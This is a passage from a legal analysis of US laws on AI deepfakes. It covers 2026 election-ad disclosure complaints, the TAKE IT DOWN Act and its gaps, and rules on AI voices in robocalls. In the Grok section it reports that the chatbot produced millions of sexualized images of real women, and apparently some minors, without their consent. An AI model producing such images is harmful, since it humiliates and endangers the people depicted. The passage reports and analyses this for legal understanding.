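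Complaints are a better guide to enforcement, and there were several in 2026. In August the New York State Democratic Party complained to the state's Board of Elections about ads by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. One shows AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, chatting in a park. According to Goldin's Associated Press report, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026), the ad names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor in small text but never mentions AI, although New York law requires it to. The Texas and Washington complaints followed in September and October. The Montana complaint led instead to the ruling against that state's law.

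The New York, Texas and Washington complaints all came from Democrats. This may reflect who was buying the ads more than who supports the laws, since Republican advertisers paid for 81 percent of the ads in Wesleyan's October count. None of these complaints had led to a reported penalty by late November.

Colorado's first case got further. In June the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, released a 45-second video against Proposition NN, a tax measure on the November ballot. In it, an AI-generated Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator who sponsored the measure, plays a grocery clerk who refuses to give a customer change because management is keeping it for education. Small text, visible for about three seconds, reads "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Kipp filed a complaint on August 5, the first day of the 90-day window, according to Wilson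 (2026) in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law*.

The state's Elections Division took up the case in September and argued that the label broke the law. The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the label was too small and too brief, but he dismissed the complaint because the 2024 law excludes satire and parody. The law defines neither term, so Cowles had to decide whether the video qualified. The division had argued that the video was ordinary political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported the dismissal on November 25. Kipp cannot file the complaint again, and two other deepfake complaints in the state are waiting for review.

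The satire exemption that defeated Kipp's case avoids the objection that brought down California's rule on labelling satire. But it protects satire even when the label is defective, which gives the maker of an attack ad a reason to make it satirical. Even a ruling for Kipp would have come too late to inform voters, because Coloradans had approved Proposition NN three weeks before the dismissal was reported.

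A campaign found guilty may still pay little. Utah's law allows a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and Oregon's up to $10,000, while the 220 ads in Wesleyan's October count cost an average of about $620,000 each to run. Some of Colorado's fines are at least 10 percent of what the advertiser paid to promote the content. Louisiana caps its fine at $2,000, but a violator who damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can also go to prison for up to two years, if a local district attorney chooses to prosecute.

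## Intimate images and the limits of the legal definition

Laws on forged intimate images are more common than laws on election deepfakes and have done better in court, but they also depend on a definition that leaves out much of the harm. The main federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It bans publishing certain intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or forged, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to comply with the removal requirement. Between those dates, Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, produced millions of sexualized pictures, many of which the Act probably doesn't cover.

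### What prosecutors must prove

The Act applies only to an "intimate visual depiction", a term Congress borrowed from *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 law that lets victims sue. A picture qualifies if it shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or the uncovered nipple of a female past puberty. It also qualifies if it shows sexual fluids on or leaving the person's body, or the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The U.S. Code prints that last item as part of the clause on fluids, where it makes no grammatical sense. Judges would probably treat it as a separate category, but a defendant could use the error to argue otherwise.

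A fake must also be a "digital forgery", which is a picture made or altered with software, AI or any other technological means. A reasonable person looking at the whole picture must also be unable to tell it from an authentic one. The definition, unlike those in many election statutes, doesn't depend on a particular tool, so it covers a photograph edited by hand.

To convict a person of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that the adult did not consent. Agreeing to have an image made, or sending it to one person, does not count as consent to publication. The image must not show a matter of public concern or something the adult voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The publication must also have caused harm, or the defendant must have intended it to. Maryland's election law leaves harm undefined, but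 Congress specified that it includes psychological, financial and reputational harm, so a victim's distress can meet this requirement. The maximum sentence is two years, or 18 months for threatening to publish.

These conditions make the Act easier to defend in court. The Supreme Court has not ruled on laws of this kind, but DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, count six state supreme courts that have upheld bans on nonconsensual pornography. Like the Act, those bans required knowledge or intent, covered only identifiable people and made exceptions for matters of public concern. Election deepfake laws have no comparable record of being upheld.

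### What the Act leaves out for adults

Suppose someone forges a picture of a colleague in a bikini, in a suggestive pose, and posts it to humiliate her. She has not consented, and the picture harms her. But the bikini covers every body part the definition lists, so the picture falls outside the definition unless it shows sexual fluids or explicit conduct.

The word "visual" excludes sound. A person who clones a woman's voice and posts a recording in which she seems to be having sex does not commit a crime under the Act, and the Act does not require the platform to remove the recording. The Act also doesn't cover sexual stories about real people, which chatbots can write, because text is not a visual depiction.

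The Act also does not cover a forged nude that its maker never publishes. In Molander's *Undressing the Law*, Alexandra Yelderman, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, says the Act does not appear to affect people who use AI to undress adults for their own enjoyment. It is less clear whether the Act applies when the maker sends the picture to one friend, because it doesn't define "publish". The 2022 law uses "disclose", which it defines to include a simple transfer, so a defendant could argue that Congress chose a narrower word in 2025. Prosecutors could answer that the Act makes exceptions for good-faith disclosures to police officers and doctors, which would be unnecessary if showing a picture to one person never counted as publication.

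The realism test excludes cartoons and crude composites. It might also exclude a forged nude stamped "AI-generated", since a reasonable viewer could then tell that it isn't authentic. The Act has no provision on labels, and a court might well disregard the stamp. A label would do little for the victim, because a forged nude can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

### The removal duty has fewer conditions

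Anyone who appears in an intimate image can ask a platform to remove it. The request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

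The person making the request does not have to show harm or prove that the publisher acted knowingly. The removal section also refers to intimate visual depictions in general rather than digital forgeries, so its wording does not require a fake to be realistic, though the list of body parts still applies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Congress also protected platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and set no penalty for a false removal request. A cautious platform will therefore remove doubtful images, including some that the definition does not cover. In an interview with Padilla for *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*, Riana Pfefferkorn,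 a policy fellow at Stanford, urged people to file requests for this reason.

The same incentive could lead platforms to remove material unrelated to intimate images. Pfefferkorn raised this concern in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), recalling that Trump had said he would use the law against unfavorable material about himself. She wants platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive and how many they grant.

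The duty is weaker against image generators. A generator can produce a slightly different picture from the same photograph in seconds, and the victim has to find and report the new picture separately because it is not an identical copy. DiResta and Szóka attribute this to the law being written for social networks that host images, not for AI providers. The law doesn't require Grok to stop users from uploading the same photograph again.

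### How the law treats minors

When a forgery shows someone under 18, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require prosecutors to prove lack of consent or actual harm. They must prove that the defendant published the image intending to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence rises to three years. But the image must still meet the same definition of an intimate visual depiction.

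The Act's new crimes exclude anything that counts as child pornography, which older federal law covers more strictly. Yelderman told Molander that under that law an image can be illegal even if nobody publishes it. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that using a computer to turn a real child's picture into such an image has been a federal crime for about 30 years. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images that involve no real child. Several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images made by altering pictures of real children, because the images harm those children.

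The older law can cover pictures of clothed minors. In 1994 Congress declared, in a note still in the U.S. Code, that an "exhibition of the genitals or pubic area" need not be nude. But the Code also requires the exhibition to be "lascivious", which courts have to judge for each picture. Yelderman says that pictures of minors in bikinis might not qualify under current case law, and DiResta and Szóka think the same of some pictures that Grok made of an underage actress.

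The strictness of this law also makes it risky for developers to test their own models. An employee who prompts a model to see whether it will produce child abuse images may be committing a crime by requesting and possessing them. Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues found that companies and their staff fear prosecution for such tests and recommended that Congress protect good-faith testing.

### The Grok episode

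Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, announced an image-editing feature on Christmas Eve 2025. A user could reply to anyone's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly in the replies. According to Padilla, Grok would not show people naked but would dress women in strings or dental floss. DiResta and Szóka describe more explicit pictures, including people wearing nothing but oil. Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis, and reported that Grok complied with about one in five.

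Demand jumped on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from then until January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users on January 8. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted the feature further on January 14, announcing that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The Times found that Grok then largely stopped responding to bikini requests but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content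 in private.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act seems to have played little part in these restrictions, since its removal duty would not take effect for another four months. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened a formal investigation. DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and public outrage for the restrictions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made the larger of the two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's full figures.

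| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted January 1 to 7 | A random sample of 20,000, from eleven days beginning December 29 |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; staff checked a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualized | At least 41 percent | 65 percent (12,995 images) |
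| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

CCDH's total has little sampling error. If the classifications are right, a sample of 20,000 images makes the 65 percent figure accurate to within about one percentage point, a margin of fewer than 50,000 images. The estimate for children is less precise because CCDH extrapolated from only 101 sexualized images of children to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

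Neither CCDH's total of 3 million nor the Times's estimate is a count of violations of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because both could include large numbers of people whose clothing covers every body part the Act lists. CCDH counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess consent, so its total may include people who asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk did. The Times left men out of its estimate, which it called conservative.

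Even the lower figure is large by the standards of earlier sources of such material. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a still image. But Grok also posted its pictures on a mainstream platform, often where the person shown would see them.

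### Which images the Act covered

Lawyers disagreed about the bikini pictures. Pfefferkorn told Padilla that many of them could be illegal. Yelderman thought that bikini pictures and other merely suggestive material would not count.

For an ordinary bikini, Yelderman's view fits the text better, since the Act requires the listed body parts to be "uncovered". Pfefferkorn's is more plausible for some of the requests Padilla quotes, such as one for a "very transparent mini-bikini", because the Act doesn't specify whether transparent cloth counts as covering. Prosecutors could also try using the clause on sexually explicit conduct. That term comes from child-pornography law, where Congress has said that an exhibition need not involve nudity, but a judge might refuse to apply that statement to pictures of adults, especially in a criminal case.

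The clause on fluids covers some pictures without any nudity. In mid-2025, months before the larger episode, users had Grok cover women's faces in something resembling semen by asking for "glue". Mary Anne Franks, a legal scholar who drafted the template for several state laws, told Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* that she had insisted on such a clause in her model provisions. Men were already making such pictures, and many legal definitions missed them because they did not necessarily show nudity. The Act covers this form of clothed abuse because a drafter already knew about it. A defendant could still claim that the picture shows only glue, but a jury could reject that if it thinks a reasonable viewer would see semen.

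*Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime* (Feldman, 2026) argues that Congress should expand the Act to cover any misappropriation of a person's likeness. That would cover the bikini pictures without having to list more body parts or garments. Feldman thinks the First Amendment allows it. But a ban on every fake image of a real person would also cover political satire, which judges have protected against much narrower laws, so it would need exceptions.

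### Whether xAI published the images or hosted them

With most fake nudes, one company makes the tool, a user posts the picture and another company hosts it. On X, a user asked for the picture, but Grok's account posted it on a platform that Grok's maker owns. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. A user could answer that they asked for the picture but didn't publish it.

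Section 230, the liability shield that defeated California's AB 2655, is mainly a defense in civil cases and against state law. It does not block federal criminal charges, as Pfefferkorn pointed out to Hendrix, so it would not protect xAI from prosecution under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

In a civil suit, xAI's position depends on who created the picture. Section 230 does not cover content that a company develops even "in part", and DiResta and Szóka argue that Grok does this when it undresses someone. Ari Waldman, a law professor, told Axios in *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that X does not automatically have immunity when people use its own AI tool to create the images. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, also says it does not protect chatbot output, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass When It Comes to Deepfake*. Yelderman,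 by contrast, considers the platform immune from civil claims but Grok's own liability an open question. She thinks victims might be able to sue the images' creators in state court for defamation or for appropriating their likeness.

A prosecutor would have more trouble with the word "knowingly". Franks saw a plausible case against Grok if a court treated it as a person, though she called that complicated. Charging xAI would avoid the question of personhood, because federal statutes generally count companies as persons. But Grok answered thousands of requests an hour, and probably no employee looked at a picture before it appeared. By early January the company must have known what people were using Grok for, but that may not amount to knowingly publishing a particular forgery of a woman who had not consented. DiResta and Szóka expect actual knowledge to be difficult to prove against a platform.

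The removal duty avoids this difficulty because a request identifies a specific picture for the platform. The duty applies to X because X is mainly a forum for users' content, and it covers any intimate image on the platform, including one that Grok made. Grok's standalone app is a harder case because sending pictures privately to the people who ask for them does not make an app a forum, and the Act's other test covers only services that publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business.

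### Prosecutions and FTC action so far

Public reports show few criminal cases under the Act. Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* mentions an April 2026 case involving a 37-year-old in its account of the Act's criminal provision. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, reports that police have arrested people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases because X reported them. Those arrests, however, concern the older law on images of children.

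When enforcement started in May 2026, the FTC opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore a removal request or have no process for making one. It also wrote to major platforms, including X, and on May 20 it sent warning letters to twelve companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothing from a photograph. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to consumers how to file a complaint. The agency does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act by early December.

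In the nudify letters, the FTC told toolmakers that they appeared to be violating the Act because they gave victims no way to request removal of images, but added that this was not a formal finding. It did not treat making the images as the violation, so a company could comply by adding a request form and honoring it, and continue making them. Minnesota has gone further and banned nudify tools, and xAI has sued to block that law, as Masnick reports.

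The FTC could also use its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. X's own rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate images, and DiResta and Szóka suggest that the FTC could argue that X deceived its users by publishing them. The agency settled a similar case in 2025 with Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, over a promise to keep child abuse images off its sites. But DiResta and Szóka warn that the Aylo case ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling, and that making a platform liable for every illegal image would push it to remove lawful ones.

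There may also be an enforcement gap. Franks predicted in 2025 that the Trump administration's FTC would never use the Act against the worst offenders, naming X. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that the government had moved many investigators and prosecutors from child exploitation cases to immigration. States have put some pressure on xAI. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and McCarter & English's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform* reports that a coalition of 35 attorneys general urged the company to disable Grok's ability to make such images.

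### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over intimate forgeries, was still a bill in June 2026, although some summaries describe it as a law enacted in 2024. The Congressional Record for January 2026 contains the Senate's message to the House that the Senate had passed the bill. The wtfvote.us tracker page *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* dates the vote to January 13, during the Grok episode, and lists the bill's latest status as "held at the desk" in the House, awaiting further action.

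The bill would expand the 2022 law, which lets people sue over the disclosure of an intimate image and claim either their actual losses or $150,000. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Senate passed Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-consensual Edits Act of 2025*, people could also sue over the production or solicitation of an intimate forgery. A victim could then have a claim against someone who made a forged nude and kept it private, or who asked a chatbot to make one. But the bill covers only intimate forgeries, so a woman whom Grok showed in an ordinary bikini would probably have no claim under it.

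## Robocalls and AI-generated voices

The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover audio, and some election statutes cover only pictures or video. The main federal limit on AI-generated voices comes from an older law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which Congress passed to stop unwanted automated phone calls. The TCPA doesn't mention AI, but in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies and broadcasters, ruled that the law covers AI-generated voices.

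### What the 1991 Act requires

Under the Act, nobody may "make any call" to a cellphone number using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has expressly consented beforehand or there is an emergency. The rule for home lines is similar, but it uses "initiate" instead of "make" and gives the FCC broader authority to grant exemptions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mentions one exemption in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026): a tax-exempt nonprofit can make up to three such calls to a home line in 30 days without consent if it honors requests to stop.

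Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for at least $500 per violation. Calling 10,000 cellphones without consent could therefore cost the caller $5 million, even if the message was true and nobody lost money.

The robocall restriction applies regardless of what the message says. Congress found that people consider automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". This has helped the restriction survive in court. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make political robocalls challenged it under the First Amendment, because Congress had added an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government. The Supreme Court agreed that the exception favored one subject over others, but it struck down only the exception. Judges could not save the election deepfake laws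 by removing an exception, because those laws apply only to election content.

### The February 2024 ruling

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirms that "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes current AI technologies that generate human voices. The FCC reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It voted unanimously, and no commenter opposed the conclusion.

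The title of the FCC's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates what the agency did. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls. The caller needs consent and must say at the start who is responsible for the call. Telemarketers must get the consent in writing and offer a way to opt out.

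None of these duties is about deception as such. A company that has a customer's consent and gives its name can call in an AI voice that the customer mistakes for a human's, without mentioning AI. A residents' association that uses an AI voice to announce a road closure accurately still breaks the rule if it calls cellphones whose owners never agreed to such calls.

Requiring consent is a reasonable fit for a law against nuisance calls but a poor fit for one against fraud, because swindlers won't ask for it. The FCC nevertheless gave fraud as a reason for the ruling, noting that a cloned voice can persuade people that a relative needs their help. State attorneys general still have to find the swindler, but the ruling makes their case easier to prove. They can sue over the artificial voice and the missing consent without having to show that the caller meant to cheat anyone. Twenty-six attorneys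 general had written in support of the ruling.

The ruling also added less than it might seem to. A cloned voice on a recording was already a "prerecorded voice", whatever software made it. An AI agent that generates its sentences during the call and answers questions was a harder case, because its owner could argue that it is equivalent to a live human agent. The FCC rejected any exception for such systems. It relied on its 2020 ruling that calls made with soundboard software fall under the Act even though a live agent chooses which recorded clips to play.

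### The New Hampshire case

The best-known AI robocall went out on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary and less than three weeks before the FCC's ruling. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 for a recording that imitated President Biden's voice. It used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to save their vote for November, though people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. Kramer told his calling vendor to display a Democratic activist's home number as the caller ID, and voters received more than 9,500 calls, according to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024).

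Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

New Hampshire had not yet passed its law on labelling election deepfakes, so prosecutors relied on general law. They charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. Kramer admitted arranging the calls. He testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI and had thought of the calls as "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

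Kramer's defense also argued that his conduct did not meet the elements of either crime. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, and it had not sanctioned the January vote. Kramer argued that the vote was therefore a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law did not cover. On the impersonation counts, the defense said that Biden's name was not in the recording and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden had not put his name on the ballot, although he won through write-in votes.

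In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell which argument persuaded them, or whether they believed him about his motive. The verdict doesn't bind any other court, and another jury might well have convicted. But it is a reason not to assume that general law will deal with a deepfake. Kramer had confessed to the conduct, the recording was public, and thousands of people had heard it, yet the defense could still contest three elements, none related to AI.

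The FCC had more success under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids knowingly sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine in May, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed the fine in September, with one commissioner dissenting. Kramer would have been just as liable if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The Act would not have applied if he had displayed his own number, however good the imitation of Biden was.

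Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer of breaking the robocall restrictions. The FCC might have been able to do so, because the message was a recording. It had previously used those restrictions to fine the men behind a 2020 voter suppression scheme $5.1 million. A case against Kramer would have required more sorting of the calls, because the rules exempt some noncommercial calls to home lines but not to cellphones.

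Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. The FCC can't collect a fine like this itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue him for the money. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the phone network, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed. The FCC alleged that Lingo had vouched for the false number without properly checking it. As with Kramer's fine, the legal case did not rely on the AI voice. Lingo, unlike Kramer, needs to stay on good terms with the FCC, so a carrier is more likely to pay than a caller.

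### A recording inside a text message

A cloned voice can also reach people without a conventional phone call. *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act's restrictions depend on the meaning of "call", "voice", and "make" or "initiate". The court decided *Howard* in January 2026 based on the meaning of "make" or "initiate".

In October 2020, the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard of Arizona a text urging him to vote, with a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded to his phone automatically but appeared as a still picture with a play button, and Howard's lawyer conceded that he had to tap it to hear anything. Howard had never consented to such messages, and he sued on behalf of everyone who had received one.

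The Ninth Circuit accepted most of his argument. It agreed that a text is a "call", because a call is an attempt to communicate by telephone and an arriving text interrupts people much as a ringing phone does. It also agreed that the video contained a prerecorded "voice". But the judges held, by two votes to one, that the committee had not *made* the call using that voice. Judge Daniel Collins wrote that the words "make" and "initiate" refer to how a call begins, and this one began with silent text and an unplayed file. He compared it to a live caller who asks whether you would like to hear a recording. He added that if the Act covered any recorded voice during a call, it would be unlawful to play someone recorded hold music if the music had vocals.

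Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect added the word "begin" to the statute. She reasoned that the text was the call and the video was part of the text, so the call used a prerecorded voice. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief supporting Howard, and its *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026) sides with Rawlinson.

The majority's reasoning is weakest on voicemail. The same court had already applied the Act to a prerecorded voicemail, which people also have to choose to play. Collins answered that someone who plays a voicemail then has to listen to a recording and nothing else. The distinction is thin, because someone who taps a video also has to listen to a recording. His better argument is that the dissent's reading would make it presumptively unlawful to text anyone a video, even a clip of a birthday party, without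 express consent.

*Howard* did not involve AI, but its reasoning applies equally to a forged video. In the nine states the Ninth Circuit covers, the voice rule doesn't require a campaign to get voters' consent before texting them a fabricated video of its opponent confessing, as long as the video doesn't start by itself. A state election law might still require a label.

### Voice notes, voice changers and incoming calls

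A voice note sent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp is even further from the wording of the Act. The cellphone rule covers calls to a *number* assigned to a cellular service, whereas an app delivers the note over the internet to an account. A plaintiff could argue that the account is tied to a phone number and that the notification interrupts people just as a text does. But even if a judge accepted this, the claim would fail under *Howard* because the recipient normally has to press play.

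It is less clear whether the Act covers a live caller who uses software to change their voice into someone else's as they talk, and neither the FCC nor an appeals court appears to have decided the question. The FCC explained that cloned voices are artificial because no person is speaking them, which suggests that the Act does not cover these calls, since a person is speaking. But the same ruling applied the Act to technology that imitates a real person's voice "to make it appear as though that person is speaking on the call". The FCC's soundboard decision also shows that having a human in control does not by itself determine whether the Act applies.

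A court might reasonably treat a caller's voice as ordinary speech if a device only lowers its pitch, but treat a real-time clone of somebody's son's voice as artificial. The distinction matters for family-emergency scams, where one convincing conversation may be enough to defraud the victim.

The Act applies only to making or initiating a call, so it doesn't cover an AI voice that answers the phone. A scammer can send a text asking the victim to call "the bank" urgently and have a cloned or invented voice answer without breaking the voice rule, though fraud law still covers the scam.

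### How firmly the ruling holds

The FCC's ruling carries less weight now than when it was issued. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a district court hearing a private lawsuit must interpret the Act for itself, respecting the FCC's view without being bound by it. The chiropractic practice in that case had sued over unwanted fax advertisements. During the case, the FCC decided that the Act's fax rules did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge treated that decision as binding. The Hobbs Act sends challenges to FCC orders directly to the appeals courts, and many judges had taken this to mean that trial courts must follow any order that an appeals court had not overturned.

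In *McLaughlin*, district courts' freedom to disagree with the FCC helped a plaintiff who wanted the Act to cover more. With AI voices it mainly helps defendants, who can now argue in any district court that the FCC was wrong. That argument would be hard to make for an ordinary cloned voice. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks asked in a statement accompanying the FCC's ruling, "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?", and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice in terms that include AI-generated sound. The National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments 2024-2025* concludes from the ruling that AI-generated calls "cannot evade TCPA coverage". That is probably right for cloned recordings, though more because of the statute's wording than the ruling. Judges may disagree about marginal cases such as the voice changer, where the wording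 is less clear.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed going further than its February ruling, in a notice with the same title, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Callers using an AI-generated voice would have had to disclose this at the start of every call and, when asking for consent, to say that it might cover AI-generated calls. The disclosure at the start of the call would have addressed one kind of deception by telling people that they were not listening to a human being, although only law-abiding callers would have complied.

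The FCC's proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice on phone calls. The consent rule can be too broad for them, since someone who types words for a computer to speak is arguably making an artificial-voice call whenever they call a friend. The FCC also asked the public whether its definition of an AI-generated call was too broad or too narrow.

Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024, a month before Donald Trump won the presidency. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it, and has instead moved towards loosening its rules. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, the FCC suggested in October 2025 that technical advances, including AI, might have made several telemarketing rules unnecessary, among them a 3 percent limit on calls that telemarketers abandon when someone answers.

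The Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, has asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. It argues that the current rules restrict free speech, and that a change would let campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, Anna Gomez, predicting "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The agency asked for public comment in September 2026, and EPIC urged it to reject the request. The FCC does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the consent requirement stayed in place through the midterm elections.

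Granting the request could also raise a constitutional problem. An exception for political calls would favor one subject over others, as the exception for calls to collect government debts did before the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020.

### The Act's test for autodialers

The Act also contains a capability-based rule, more than thirty years older than the ones for frontier models. It forbids using an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call a cellphone without consent, even if a live person does the talking. Congress defined an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them.

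The word "capacity" caused trouble once phones became computers. In 2015 the FCC decided that the word covered what equipment could do after some modification, such as installing new software. The FCC also said that a call could violate the Act even if the caller never used the autodialing function. Trade groups and companies challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit observed that downloading an app can turn any smartphone into an autodialer, so the FCC's reading made every smartphone an autodialer. The judges imagined a woman who gets a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texts him an invitation to a party. Under the FCC's reading, she would break federal law and owe at least $500 if she lacked his prior consent. The court held that Congress could not have meant to cover the most common kind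 of phone in the country and set aside the FCC's interpretation as unreasonable.

The court also noted that a broad reading of "capacity" would cause far fewer problems if the rule applied only when a caller actually *used* the autodialing function, because hardly anyone sending a party invitation generates random phone numbers. This would in effect add a condition about use to a rule about capability. But nobody in the case had challenged the FCC's contrary view, so the court didn't decide the point.

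The Supreme Court dealt with another part of the definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid kept receiving texts warning that someone had tried to log in to his Facebook account, although he had never had one. Facebook sent these alerts automatically to numbers stored in its database. Duguid argued that equipment was an autodialer if it could *store* and dial numbers, and that the phrase about a random or sequential number generator applied only to *producing* numbers. The Ninth Circuit had agreed with him.

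All nine justices ruled for Facebook. The Court held that the phrase applies to both verbs, so equipment must use such a generator either to store numbers or to produce them. It reasoned that a phrase following a short list and a comma normally modifies the whole list. It also considered the problem Congress faced in 1991, when machines dialing random numbers reached emergency lines and machines dialing in sequence tied up all of a business's lines at once. The Court also worried that a broader reading would cover ordinary smartphones, because almost any modern phone can store numbers and dial them automatically.

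Most companies now call or text people on a list of customers, debtors or voters instead of dialing at random. After *Duguid*, the equipment they use is generally not an autodialer. Plaintiffs relied on a footnote in the opinion suggesting that equipment might qualify if it used a random number generator to choose the order in which to call numbers on a list. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that an autodialer must generate the phone numbers themselves.

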